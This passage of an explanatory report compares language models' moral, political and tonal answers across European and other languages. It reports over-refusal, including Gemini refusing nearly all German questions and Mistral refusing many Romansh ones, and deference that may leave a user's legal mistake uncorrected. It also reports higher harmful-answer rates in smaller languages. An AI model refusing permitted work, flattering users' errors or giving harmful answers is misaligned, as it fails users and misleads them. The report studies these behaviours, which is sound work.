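| Civic rules | False benefit claims, fare dodging, tax cheating, taking bribes | Much stricter in most countries, with little variation |
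| Personal morality | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Near the Western range in all languages, so further from opinion elsewhere |
| Public order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting outside the West, mixed within it |
| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting, and more varied than the public |

On civic rules, the model condemned nearly everything in every language. Western respondents were also more lenient than the model, so this is not a Western bias.

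The best evidence that the model leans towards Western values comes from its answers on personal morality. Opinion on homosexuality and abortion varies widely between countries, but the model's scores stayed close to those of Western populations. This implies that the model was more accepting than the public in most other countries. However, one passage of the paper describes the model as more restrictive, which contradicts the researchers' explanation that Western respondents are more accepting of both. It is therefore less certain that the model was more accepting than that its scores were close to Western ones.

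The paper is also unclear about public order. The results section reports a consistent shift outside the West, but the discussion reports no strong distortion along cultural lines.

Political violence is the only domain with a single question. People in nearly all countries reject it, while the model's answers ranged from rejection to past the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues think the answer depends on how the model interprets "political violence". The phrase may suggest a riot in one language and an assassination in another. A translator can't easily fix this without changing a question that people have already answered.

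The individual scores for Poland, Czechia and Greece appear only in an online chart, and the paper does not discuss them. They come from about 13 questions and one small model, which is too little to support firm conclusions about any one country.

How a model is tested can also change the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) tested models in three languages with World Values Survey data from five countries. How closely their answers matched public opinion depended significantly on whether the models reasoned before answering, and on whether the researchers took the most likely answer or a random sample. The usual methods can make a model look either more or less like the public than it is. Vicario and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reply without comment and sampled its answers, so a model that reasons first might give different results.

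### Newer models and individual Europeans

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) compared ten newer models with individual people instead of national averages. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Medium 3.5. They were compared with 50,116 respondents to the 2023–2024 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel.

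The researchers asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and used its most frequent answer. They scored the match between a person and a model on each question as

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and averaged the scores over the questions that all the models answered. On a five-point scale, a person who chooses 1 and a model that chooses 4 get a score of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

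Averages for the ten models ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, and a model that always answers 3 on a five-point scale can't score below 0.6, whoever it is compared with. A high score may therefore reflect cautious answers more than shared values.

The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of about 0.09, equivalent to almost half a step on a five-point scale or one step on a scale from 0 to 10. They generally matched people in Scandinavia and central Europe better than people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Adjusting for differences in education, religion, income and other characteristics hardly changed the gaps between countries.

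Within countries, the models were also closer to people with more education and more money, and closer to Protestants than to Eastern Orthodox Christians and Muslims, by up to 0.05.

All the questions were in English, so the study shows whose opinions the models' English answers resemble, but not whether asking in Bulgarian would produce answers closer to Bulgarians' views. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that using the local language would not be enough to close the gap, although that model is much older.

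### The case for the same values everywhere

Piper would prefer that models not follow local opinion. In her view, a model is right to answer that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, and it should give that answer in Hindi and Arabic as well as in English. She would leave people who want a sexist chatbot to build their own.

Piper also argues that no neutral alternative exists, since removing the bias of the modern internet would only introduce another. She adds that common answers help people live in "a single shared reality" instead of separate bubbles.

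The first argument is most convincing for the examples she chooses. It is weaker for questions like whether adult children have the main duty to care for a sick parent. In all eight languages, the larger Llama model agreed that they do. The answer is perfectly consistent, but nothing shows that it is right for a family in Prague or in Lisbon, and a model that always gave this answer would give it to millions of people in very different circumstances.

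Consistency also does not guarantee good values. DeepSeek could make its answers about protests uniform by discouraging protesters in English too. The quality of a shared reality depends on the developer that shapes it, and users in smaller countries have little influence over any of the large developers. Piper partly addresses this by also wanting models to help users make the strongest cases for and against their own views.

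### The case for adapting to speakers

The argument for adaptation starts from the fact that people learn their moral views in a community. Vicario and colleagues describe the hope that a model working in a language will draw on the values in texts by its speakers. They warn that a model whose judgments differ from those of the speakers could shift public opinion, polarise debate or make people less willing to accept the technology.

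Advice that ignores local expectations may be less useful, even to someone who decides to defy them. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home, for example, has to live with what her relatives and neighbours think of her decision.

People who share a language may not share a culture. Nearly all the survey questionnaires in Spain were in Spanish, as were all of those in Mexico, Argentina and Peru, so a model that adapts only to the language must treat these countries alike. Greek, spoken in both Greece and Cyprus, presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Migration causes a similar problem. A few respondents in Norway completed their questionnaires in Polish, and the language alone doesn't show whether their values are closer to those of people in Norway or in Poland.

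Asking users where they live would solve only part of the problem, because an individual's views can differ widely from the national average. If half a country rates abortion 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5, a view that nobody holds. Wightman and colleagues found that a person's country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well individuals matched a model. Adding 15 characteristics such as age, religion and income raised this to between 28% and 43%. More than half of the variation remained unexplained, so a model given all these facts about a user would still often predict that person's values wrongly.

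Adapting a model's answers to local majority opinion would least serve people who disagree with that majority. In all six languages, ChatGPT advised a parent with a gay son to be supportive. If it had followed majority opinion in a country where most people condemn homosexuality, the son would have been worse off.

A milder form of adaptation avoids some of these problems. The model can describe what people in a country tend to think, as it might describe a law, without presenting that view as its own. The woman with the ailing father would learn what her neighbours may expect and could still make up her own mind.

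### Does it depend on whether an answer can be checked?

As a compromise, Vicario and colleagues suggest treating a difference between languages as a flaw in the model when outsiders can verify the answer, but accepting that it may be legitimate when the answer depends on social and cultural norms. This fits the distinction between statements of law and value judgments. It would let a model give the same notice period for a Czech lease in every language while varying its answers about family duties.

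Survey questions are hard to sort into fact and opinion. The European Values Study includes the statement that many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated, whose truth depends largely on evidence even though it sounds like an opinion. The smaller Llama model agreed with it in five languages, disagreed in two and was neutral in one, while the larger one disagreed in seven. The European Social Survey asks whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. This question has a scientific answer, yet Wightman and colleagues include it among their questions on values and opinions. A model that answers it correctly therefore scores lower on agreement with people who answer it incorrectly.

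Some answers shouldn't vary between languages, even though they can't be checked. No experiment can prove that women have as much right to a job as men. All seven models in the study by Labat and colleagues gave answers supporting that equal right in all eight languages, and few people would want those answers to change wherever a survey finds a majority against it.

Developers have also not settled how much variation between languages is desirable, and Anthropic has expressed uncertainty about it. One possible rule is that a model's answers should be the same in every language on people's basic rights but can vary on how people choose to live. Its answers on equal access to jobs would then stay the same, while its answers on the balance between work and spare time could differ. The duty to care for a sick parent would still be hard to classify, because it concerns both what the parent is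 owed and how the child wants to live.

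## Swiss referendum questions in four languages

A model that judges family duties differently in Czech and in Spanish may be responding to the country it associates with each language. Swiss federal votes remove this ambiguity because all voters decide on the same proposal under the same constitution, and the government explains it in German, French, Italian and Romansh. If a model answers yes to a proposal in German and no in Italian, the difference cannot be due to jurisdiction.

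Barmettler (2026), in *The Invisible Coalition Partner*, asked nine leading models to answer yes or no to 48 of these proposals, from votes held between 2021 and 2026, in all four languages. Google's Gemini refused nearly all the questions in German, which left eight models to compare.

### Where the texts came from

The wording came from the booklet that the government sends to voters. Article 11 of the *Languages Act* (2007), as reproduced on droit-bilingue.ch, requires documents for federal votes to appear in Romansh as well as in the three larger languages. According to *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023), the booklet presents the views of parliament, the government and, where there is one, the committee behind the proposal, and aims for overall balance.

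Barmettler used three versions of each text. The results by language below come from the shortest, the booklet's own summary, which gives no arguments for or against.

Most of the French, Italian and Romansh wording was probably translated. The Federal Chancellery's *The Language Services of the Federal Administration* (2012) explains that officials draft mainly in German, sometimes in French and hardly ever in Italian. Before printing, they compare the German, French and Italian versions.

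The booklets nevertheless match closely in all four languages. In *Swiss4Arg*, Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) aligned the arguments for and against 53 federal proposals. To give every segment the same content in each language, they had to merge only about seven sentences per text and rewrote none. Native speakers then labelled each segment as a claim, a supporting premise or neither. French and German annotators agreed with each other about as often as annotators who shared a language.

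Barmettler's prompts were less closely matched across languages than the booklets, because the title and date of the vote stayed in German in all four versions. The prompt with the Romansh summary therefore also had a German title, which may have made the model's answers more similar across languages than they would be for someone writing only in Romansh.

### Consistency of the eight models

Barmettler counted a model as consistent on a proposal only if all its answers matched, leaving out any language in which it refused.

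| Model | Consistent votes (of 48) | Consistency | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude | 45 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen | 40 | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok | 40 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 37 | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
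| Llama | 28 | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral | 24 | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

This measure is stricter than comparing two languages at a time, since one differing answer out of four makes the whole vote inconsistent. Llama's 58.3% means that between 72% and 79% of language pairs match.

Qwen and Grok have the same score, but Grok's is less impressive because it answered no to almost everything. If its answers in the four languages were independent, all four would still be no on about 61% of votes (0.94 × 0.83 × 0.90 × 0.87). Under the same assumption, Qwen's four answers would match, whether all yes or all no, on about 12%.

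Most of Llama's inconsistency comes from Italian, in which it voted yes on 45 of the 48 proposals. Because it voted no in Italian on only three, at least 25 of its 28 consistent votes were yes in every language. It voted yes 31 times in German, 26 in French and 28 in Romansh, which is at most 6, 1 and 3 more than those 25. These three languages could therefore disagree on at most 10 proposals, so without Italian, Llama would be consistent on at least 38 of the 48, or 79%.

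A shortage of Italian text is an unlikely explanation, since Romansh has far less text and Llama's Romansh answers were much closer to its German answers than its Italian ones were. The wording of the Italian instructions may have made Llama more likely to answer yes, but the study used only one wording.

Each model also answered with its randomness turned off, and the study does not report how often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question again. The nearest substitute is how often models kept their answer when the text became longer, which they did on 81% to 96% of votes. Llama and Mistral changed their answers far more often when the language changed than when the text became longer, but GPT-5.4 did not.

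### Why few differences are significant

Barmettler compared each pair of languages with McNemar's test, which uses only the votes on which a model's two answers differ. If language has no overall effect, a switch from no to yes should be as likely as a switch from yes to no. The test measures how unlikely the observed imbalance between the two kinds of switch would be in that case.

Command A voted yes on 19 proposals in Italian and 26 in Romansh. The strongest possible evidence of a language effect would be seven switches, all in the same direction. The probability of an imbalance that extreme is

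2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016

This would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if it were the only test. But eight models with six language pairs each make 48 tests, and about two would pass by luck even if language never mattered. Barmettler therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold according to how many results are significant. Seven pairs passed, three for Llama (all involving Italian) and four for Mistral. An eighth would have needed a p-value of at most 8/48 × 0.05 ≈ 0.008, or about eight switches in one direction and none in the other.

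Like equal accuracy scores, this test can miss inconsistency, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. No test detected inconsistency in Command A's answers, although they were inconsistent on 11 of the 48 proposals. The consistency score is more useful to a voter.

### Mistral's missing answers

Excluding refusals, Mistral answered yes to 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. It refused 20 of the 48 Romansh questions (42%), so the 82% is 23 yeses out of 28 answers.

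If each refusal counted as a no, the Romansh figure would be

23 / 48 ≈ 48%

If each refusal counted as a yes, the figure would be 43 / 48 ≈ 90%. A refusal is neither a yes nor a no, but the two figures show how much the result depends on the questions Mistral did not answer.

Refusals make the size of the language effect uncertain, but not its direction. Mistral answered yes to only 8 proposals in German. Even if all 8 were among the 28 that it answered in Romansh, its German yes rate on those 28 would be 29%, more than 50 points lower than in Romansh.

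Refusals inflated Mistral's consistency score. When Mistral refused in Romansh, the study checked only whether its remaining answers matched, so a refusal removed a chance to disagree. According to the published figures, Mistral had only 8 yeses in German, so it can have voted yes in all four languages on at most 8 proposals. It had only 5 noes in Romansh, so it can have voted no in all four on at most 5. At most 13 proposals can therefore have received four matching answers, and at least 11 of the 24 votes counted as consistent must include a refusal.

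If a refusal counts as a different response from a yes or a no, Mistral's consistency falls from 50% to at most 27%. A model that answered every question in German and refused every question in the other languages would score 100% under the study's rule.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when comparing the opinions a model does express. It is misleading as a measure of what users get, because it hides cases where a German speaker gets an answer and a Romansh speaker doesn't. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the number of yeses, noes and refusals in each language. In Romansh, Mistral gave 23 yeses, 5 noes and 20 refusals. Barmettler's paper reports the refusal rate, but the summary on his website gives the swing from 17% to 82% without it.

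### Swiss opinion and remembered results

German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland often vote differently, a divide known as the *Röstigraben*. If models absorbed the opinions of each language's speakers, a model's German and French answers should differ most on the proposals that divided the regions most.

Barmettler found no such pattern. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.23, slightly opposite to the predicted direction and not significant. With 48 votes, the study had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so it could have missed a modest link. The comparison also covered only two languages, between which no model differed significantly, and left out Italian and Romansh, where the large differences were.

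Memorisation is a bigger problem for the models at the top of the table. GPT-5.4's answers matched the result on 47 of the 48 proposals, including 12 of the 13 closest votes. A model that judged each proposal on its merits would be unlikely to match the majority so often in close votes. GPT-5.4 had probably read about many of the results during pretraining, and the German title and date would have helped it recognise the vote in any language.

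Barmettler argues that memory does not affect the comparison between languages, because a model that had memorised the results would answer consistently, and Llama and Mistral did not. This is a fair defence of the findings about those two models, but not of those about GPT-5.4, because consistent recall would look the same as consistent judgment. Barmettler also checked votes held after a model's release and found no clear drop in how often its answers matched the results, but he gives figures only for Command A and Llama, with eight later votes each.

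### Politics that change with the test

Barmettler's main finding is about political leaning rather than language. He also asked 66 models, in German, the 75 questions from Smartvote, a website that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. He compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of parliament. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and less with each party further to the right.

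On the ballot proposals, most of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte and the FDP, two parties nearer the centre. The exception was Claude, which was closest to the Green Liberals on both tests. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it would vote with the left or the right on real proposals.

Barmettler favours the explanation that Smartvote questions are about principles, while a ballot proposal is a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that becomes more cautious when costs are involved will agree with them less often without becoming more conservative. Grok's votes fit this explanation well, since it voted no on progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

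Barmettler's description of Grok and Mistral as averse to change fits Mistral only in some languages. In German, the two models voted against 83% to 94% of proposals. In Romansh, Mistral accepted most of the proposals on which it gave an answer.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared nine models with the votes of parties in three national parliaments, including Spain's. The models sided mostly with left-wing, green and social-democratic parties, even though these proposals were also concrete. Something other than concreteness may therefore have moved models towards the centre in the Swiss test. One possibility is that they recalled the results of the Swiss votes. Centrist parties are usually on the winning side, so a model that recalled the results would appear to share their politics.

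### What Romansh can show about larger languages

Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) report in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* that Romansh has about 40,000 to 60,000 speakers. They gathered about 140 million tokens of Romansh text from the web, newspapers, schoolbooks and other sources. Polish, Czech and Greek are much larger languages than Romansh, though still small compared with English. The encoder described in *MrBERT*, for example, trained on roughly 300 times as much Polish text.

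The Romansh in the voting booklets also differs from what most speakers write. They write five regional varieties, some of which are hard for speakers of the others to understand. Federal documents appear only in Rumantsch Grischun, a standard that linguists constructed in the 1980s, as the Federal Chancellery explains in *Romansh*. Most speakers can at best read it. A voter in the Engadine valley would type a question to a chatbot in a different variety from the one Barmettler tested.

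Models also read Romansh much better than they write it. In *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter, and Vallader* (2025), Vamvas and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their spelling matched a human version. GPT-4o scored 74 from Rumantsch Grischun into German and 65 in the other direction. For Sutsilvan, the smallest regional variety, it scored 64 into German and 41 from German. Answering yes or no to a ballot proposal requires only reading, so the Swiss test doesn't measure how well models write Romansh, which is harder for them.

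Within those limits, GPT-5.4's result is encouraging for larger languages. It gave almost the same answers in Romansh as in German, and Conrad and colleagues found that it labelled arguments slightly better in Romansh than in French or German. If a strong model can understand an official text in a language with so little training data, it should usually understand one in Polish, Czech or Greek. Romansh has an advantage over Greek, though, because it is closely related to Italian and French and uses the Latin alphabet.

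Mistral's swing does not imply a similar one in Polish, since a model may handle a language with 300 times as much text quite differently. But more text may not be enough, because Llama's largest shift was in Italian, which has tens of millions of speakers. The test could be only partly repeated in Poland, Czechia or Greece, because none of them publishes its ballot papers in four national languages. Researchers would have to translate the questions and check the translations themselves.

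## The values Claude expresses in twenty languages

People usually get more from a chatbot than a yes or no to a ballot proposal. A reply can also encourage, warn or contradict them, and this mix may change with the language even when the answer stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) measures such differences in 309,815 real conversations in the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai.

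The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, dates the conversations to two weeks in May 2026. Anthropic kept only those in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, which probably excluded most plain questions about what a law says. The sample was split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with about 5,000 conversations per model in each language.

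### From 3,307 values to four axes

The list of values came from *Values in the Wild*, an earlier Anthropic study that Ganguli co-wrote. The study defined a value as any normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, and found 3,307 values in the replies of older Claude models. This definition covers only what Claude writes and does not imply that Claude holds values as a person does.

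For the new study, the researchers merged values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. Sonnet 4.6 then read each conversation and labelled each value as present or absent in Claude's replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

The researchers controlled for these last three because people use Claude for different things in different languages. Suppose Claude is warm in 60% of conversations about relationships and 20% of those about business, whatever the language. If 70% of Hindi conversations and 30% of Russian ones are about relationships, and the rest are about business, Claude will be warm in 48% of Hindi conversations (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 32% of Russian ones. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the topics and disappears when researchers compare conversations on the same topic.

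The study then used a technique called dimensionality reduction to find values that tend to occur together. Replies labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate", so these values form the two ends of one axis. A conversation's position on the axis depends on which end has more of its labels, and a language's position is the average over its conversations.

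| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages furthest towards each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
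| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility / focus on results, optimisation | Dutch / Indonesian |

The values Claude expressed varied most between languages on warmth versus rigour and on candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Dutch, it was quicker to admit its errors.

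Anthropic discusses eight of the 20 languages by name: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Russian. Polish, Czech and Greek are not among them. Polish and Czech are related to Russian, but that is a poor reason to expect Claude to express the same rigour in them as in Russian. When Vicario and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini survey questions, its answers did not group by language family.

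### Small shifts in a very large sample

The text of the study ranks the languages without giving the size of the gaps. For the three models, it gives positions in standard deviations (σ) from the average of all conversations, which helps to show what a shift on these axes means for a user. Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14σ towards deference and Opus 4.7 is 0.24σ towards caution, a gap of 0.38σ. If positions follow a bell curve, the chance that a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one is

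Φ(0.38 / √2) ≈ 0.61

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With no difference between the models, the chance would be 0.50. Someone who had one conversation with each model would therefore find Sonnet the more cautious of the two about four times in ten.

The sample can detect much smaller shifts, because with about 15,500 conversations per language, the margin of error on each language's average position is about 0.016σ. A difference between two languages can therefore be statistically significant but too small for any one user to notice.

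The four axes together capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture only about 1.2% (4 / 339), so the patterns are real. The other 85% of the variation lies outside these axes, so two languages with the same position on all four could still differ in other ways.

Some of the axes also pair values that are not strict opposites. The Decoder reports that more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigour, but that depth and brevity could occur in the same conversation, as could candour and execution. Accommodation and respect for preferences count towards both deference and brevity, so Arabic's positions on those two axes may partly reflect the same replies.

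A more serious problem is that a Claude model did the labelling. If Sonnet 4.6 labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, Hindi replies will score as warm even when a Hindi speaker would find them neutral. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it does not rule out some remaining bias. It also points out that the models' profiles match their reputations, with Sonnet 4.6 known as warm and Opus 4.7 as rigorous. The Decoder notes that this is not an independent check, because Anthropic had itself described the models in similar terms. The match is also relevant only to the comparison between models, not the one between languages.

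The study tested only Claude models. Amayuelas and colleagues, who measured political slant instead, found that language affected different models in partly similar ways. The average pattern of ten models predicted that of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. Other chatbots may therefore also change their tone with the language, though not necessarily in the same direction as Claude.

### The same rule, with and without a warning

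Anthropic gives a hypothetical example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of the plan because Claude framed its assessment differently. The researchers compared different users' conversations, adjusting for what those users had asked, and did not give Claude the same plan in both languages. Their results therefore can't be converted into a rate of cross-lingual consistency, which requires asking the same questions in each language.

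They also don't show whether Claude reached different verdicts, meaning the rule it states or the judgment it gives. Claude could call the plan too risky in both languages, gently in Hindi and bluntly in Russian, or it could recommend going ahead in only one of them. Both cases might look the same on the warmth axis.

In legal advice, a difference in caution can matter even when the verdict is the same. Suppose two shoppers in Athens each ask Claude whether they can return a wardrobe bought online, one writing in English and the other in Arabic. Both replies correctly give the EU's 14-day right to withdraw. Only the English reply warns that the right does not cover goods made to the buyer's specifications. A researcher who checks only for the 14 days will score the replies as identical.

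The missing warning does no harm if the wardrobes are standard models, but if they were made to measure, the shopper who wrote in Arabic may pay to ship hers back and get no refund.

More caution isn't always better. If the English reply had warned that every case is different and recommended a lawyer, it might have discouraged the shopper from using a right she clearly had.

Deference to the user can change the legal judgment in a reply. For example, a shopper might mistakenly believe a friend who says she has 30 days to return a wardrobe, and ask only for help wording the letter. If Claude drafts the letter as asked, it leaves her mistake uncorrected. Claude corrected details more often in English and Russian than in other languages, so this kind of error could be more common elsewhere. Anthropic did not count how often Claude accepted a false statement about the law.

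A paired test could measure this by scoring the rule, the relevant exceptions and any general warnings separately. It should also include questions that contain a mistake, because a model that can state the rule in both languages when asked may mention it unprompted in only one.

### Claude in Romanian and five other languages

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) did use paired questions. Baluta, a former teacher at the US Defense Language Institute who spent 12 years assessing people's language skills, wrote 12 prompts in English and translated them into French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. The prompts ranged from simple facts to moral reasoning and emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each prompt three times in each of the six languages in one week of April 2026, for a total of 216 replies.

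Baluta first compared the replies automatically, by length, format and shared wording. She then read the replies to five of the prompts in all six languages and judged them by the standards that US government examiners apply to human speakers.

| Language | Average words per reply | Replies with a list |
|---|---|---|
| French | 266 | 75% |
| Spanish | 240 | 72% |
| Italian | 239 | 72% |
| Romanian | 220 | 64% |
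| English | 213 | 72% |
| German | 205 | 64% |

The French replies were 30% longer than the German ones but did not necessarily contain 30% more information, because German often uses one word where French uses three, such as *Mietvertrag* for *contrat de location* (a rental contract). Romanian replies were only 3% longer than English ones. The gap in the use of lists, 64% against 75%, is a difference of only four replies, since 36 replies were collected per language and these percentages represent 23 and 27 of them.

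In one deliberately vague prompt, the user wrote "They said it would be better if we didn't come" and asked what to do, without explaining who "they" were. In German, Claude asked for more information all three times before giving any advice. In English, it also asked, but more warmly. In Romanian, it briefly noted that the answer depended on the context, then gave practical advice based on the most likely reading. The paper's accounts of the Spanish responses conflict. According to the results section, Claude gave advice without mentioning the ambiguity, but according to the discussion, it set out several readings and asked for more context.

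Baluta links these differences to the habits of each language's speakers, such as a German preference for precision. Three replies to one prompt are too few to establish that, but if a model tends to assume the most likely reading, this would matter for legal questions. A tenant in Moldova who asks in Romanian about notice periods could get Romania's rule, and a Greek speaker in Cyprus could get Greece's.

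The replies about emotional support gave much the same advice in every language: listen, don't play down the problem, ask directly about self-harm and suggest professional help. Only the German replies named a crisis line and gave its number. For someone in danger, that matters more than a difference in warmth. Baluta attributes the German result to trust in institutions. A simpler explanation for the lack of a number in English is that English speakers live in many countries, so no single number would suit them all. That explanation doesn't work for Italian or Romanian, most of whose speakers live in one country.

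Claude's replies on how to honour an elderly relative who has died drew less on local customs. The Romanian replies never mentioned the Orthodox memorial service (*parastas*), the food given away in memory of the dead (*pomană*) or the sweet boiled wheat that goes with them (*coliva*). Baluta, who speaks Romanian at a near-native level, thought they read like a translation of an English template. They did put the dead person's faith first, whereas the German replies listed religion as one option among several. A general answer may suit a Romanian speaker who isn't Orthodox, but Claude could have mentioned the customs without assuming the family follows them.

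Claude was more generic on some subjects than on others. In its Romanian description of a rainy afternoon, umbrellas opened like mushrooms after rain, an image Baluta recognises as Romanian. When explaining neural networks, Claude used a comparison to tasting wine in the Romanian version, throwing darts in the German and estimating flat prices in the French. The choice of comparison doesn't affect whether the explanation is correct.

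The study offers little evidence on moral verdicts. Baluta compared the replies to the moral prompts only by how many short strings of letters they shared with the English reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. The moral prompts averaged 0.145, against 0.049 for creative writing and 0.250 for a prompt about language itself. This score doesn't measure agreement, since a Romanian reply that condemns the same act as the English one may share few strings with it, and a reply that disagrees may share many. Baluta has published the prompts, so another researcher could repeat the test and compare the judgments directly.

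### How much should the tone vary?

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences between languages, though it suspects that the uneven amount and type of training data plays a part. It is also unsure how much variation is desirable. Claude may be following the different conversational norms of each language, but it may also match the behaviour Anthropic intended more closely in some languages than in others, which would give some users a worse service. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to show, does not specify how they should vary with language.

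Anthropic suggests asking users how the differences affect their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions. This is a sensible way to settle questions of tone, since a remark that seems frank in Dutch might seem rude in Hindi, and speakers of each language are the best judges of how it sounds. It also avoids some of the difficulty of deciding whether a model's moral views should follow local opinion, because a model can soften its wording without changing its judgment.

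User surveys are less suited to finding missing information. The shopper whose reply left out the exception for made-to-measure goods might rate it highly because it was friendly and contained the answer she hoped for. She would learn about the exception only when the shop refused the refund.

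## Refusals in English and in smaller European languages

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer, and whether they do can depend on the language of the request.

Language can affect both over-refusal and the opposite fault, answering a harmful request. Researchers measure each with its own rate:

- The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

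A single refusal rate for all requests can hide both faults, as in this invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each language:

| | English | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 20 |
| Refusals among all 200 requests | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful-answer rate | 5% | 20% |
| Over-refusal rate | 5% | 20% |

The model refuses half of all requests in both languages but makes each kind of error four times as often in Greek. In this example, every harmful request the model doesn't refuse gets a harmful answer. In practice, a model can also reply safely without refusing, for instance by telling someone who asks about a dangerous drug where to get help.

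### Early warnings

The first tests mostly found weaker safeguards in languages with little text online. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, studied all 24 official EU languages using GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, both now more than two years old. They found that attempts to get harmful answers tended to succeed more often in the languages with less data. They also warned that measures against such attempts can make a model refuse harmless requests.

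Over-refusal also varied between languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 2 models generally refused harmless requests more often in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. The paper suggests that models become more cautious in languages in which they have had little safety training. Newer results for Maltese mostly suggest the opposite.

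### Harmful requests in twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested open models in 12 European languages, including Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian but not Greek or Maltese. They used 1,400 harmful requests per language, 100 in each of 14 categories such as fraud, hate and invasion of privacy. Two safety classifiers labelled the replies, and GPT-4o mini provided the final label when theirs differed.

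| Harmful-answer rate (%) | English | Polish | Czech | Slovenian | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20 billion) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 6.7 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 23.4 | 22.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 5.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion) | 37.6 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 42.5 | 28.1 | 31.7 |

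The table omits the Llama models because the paper gives two different Polish rates for the smaller Llama 3.1 model, 2.25% and 13.21%.

The two Qwen models' rates of harmful answers differ by less than 4 points in English but by 18 points in Lithuanian. A developer who tested only in English could easily conclude that the smaller model was nearly as safe as the larger one. Unlike in the other smaller languages, both Qwen models gave slightly fewer harmful answers in Polish than in English. Mistral Nemo's rates are similar in English, Polish and Czech, but only because it answered more than a third of the harmful requests in each language.

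A model wrote the requests separately in each language from the same categories and examples, so they are not matched across languages, and some of the differences may come from the requests themselves. A researcher checked 100 examples per language, using machine translations, and judged at least 98 of them dangerous in every language.

OpenAI's gpt-oss had the lowest rates, but its refusals were nearly always the same English sentence, which someone who can't read English would not recognize as a refusal. Only 15% of its replies to Polish requests were in Polish, and 24% of its replies to Czech requests were in Czech.

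The test contained no harmless requests, so it can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses too much.

### Harmful requests with harmless twins

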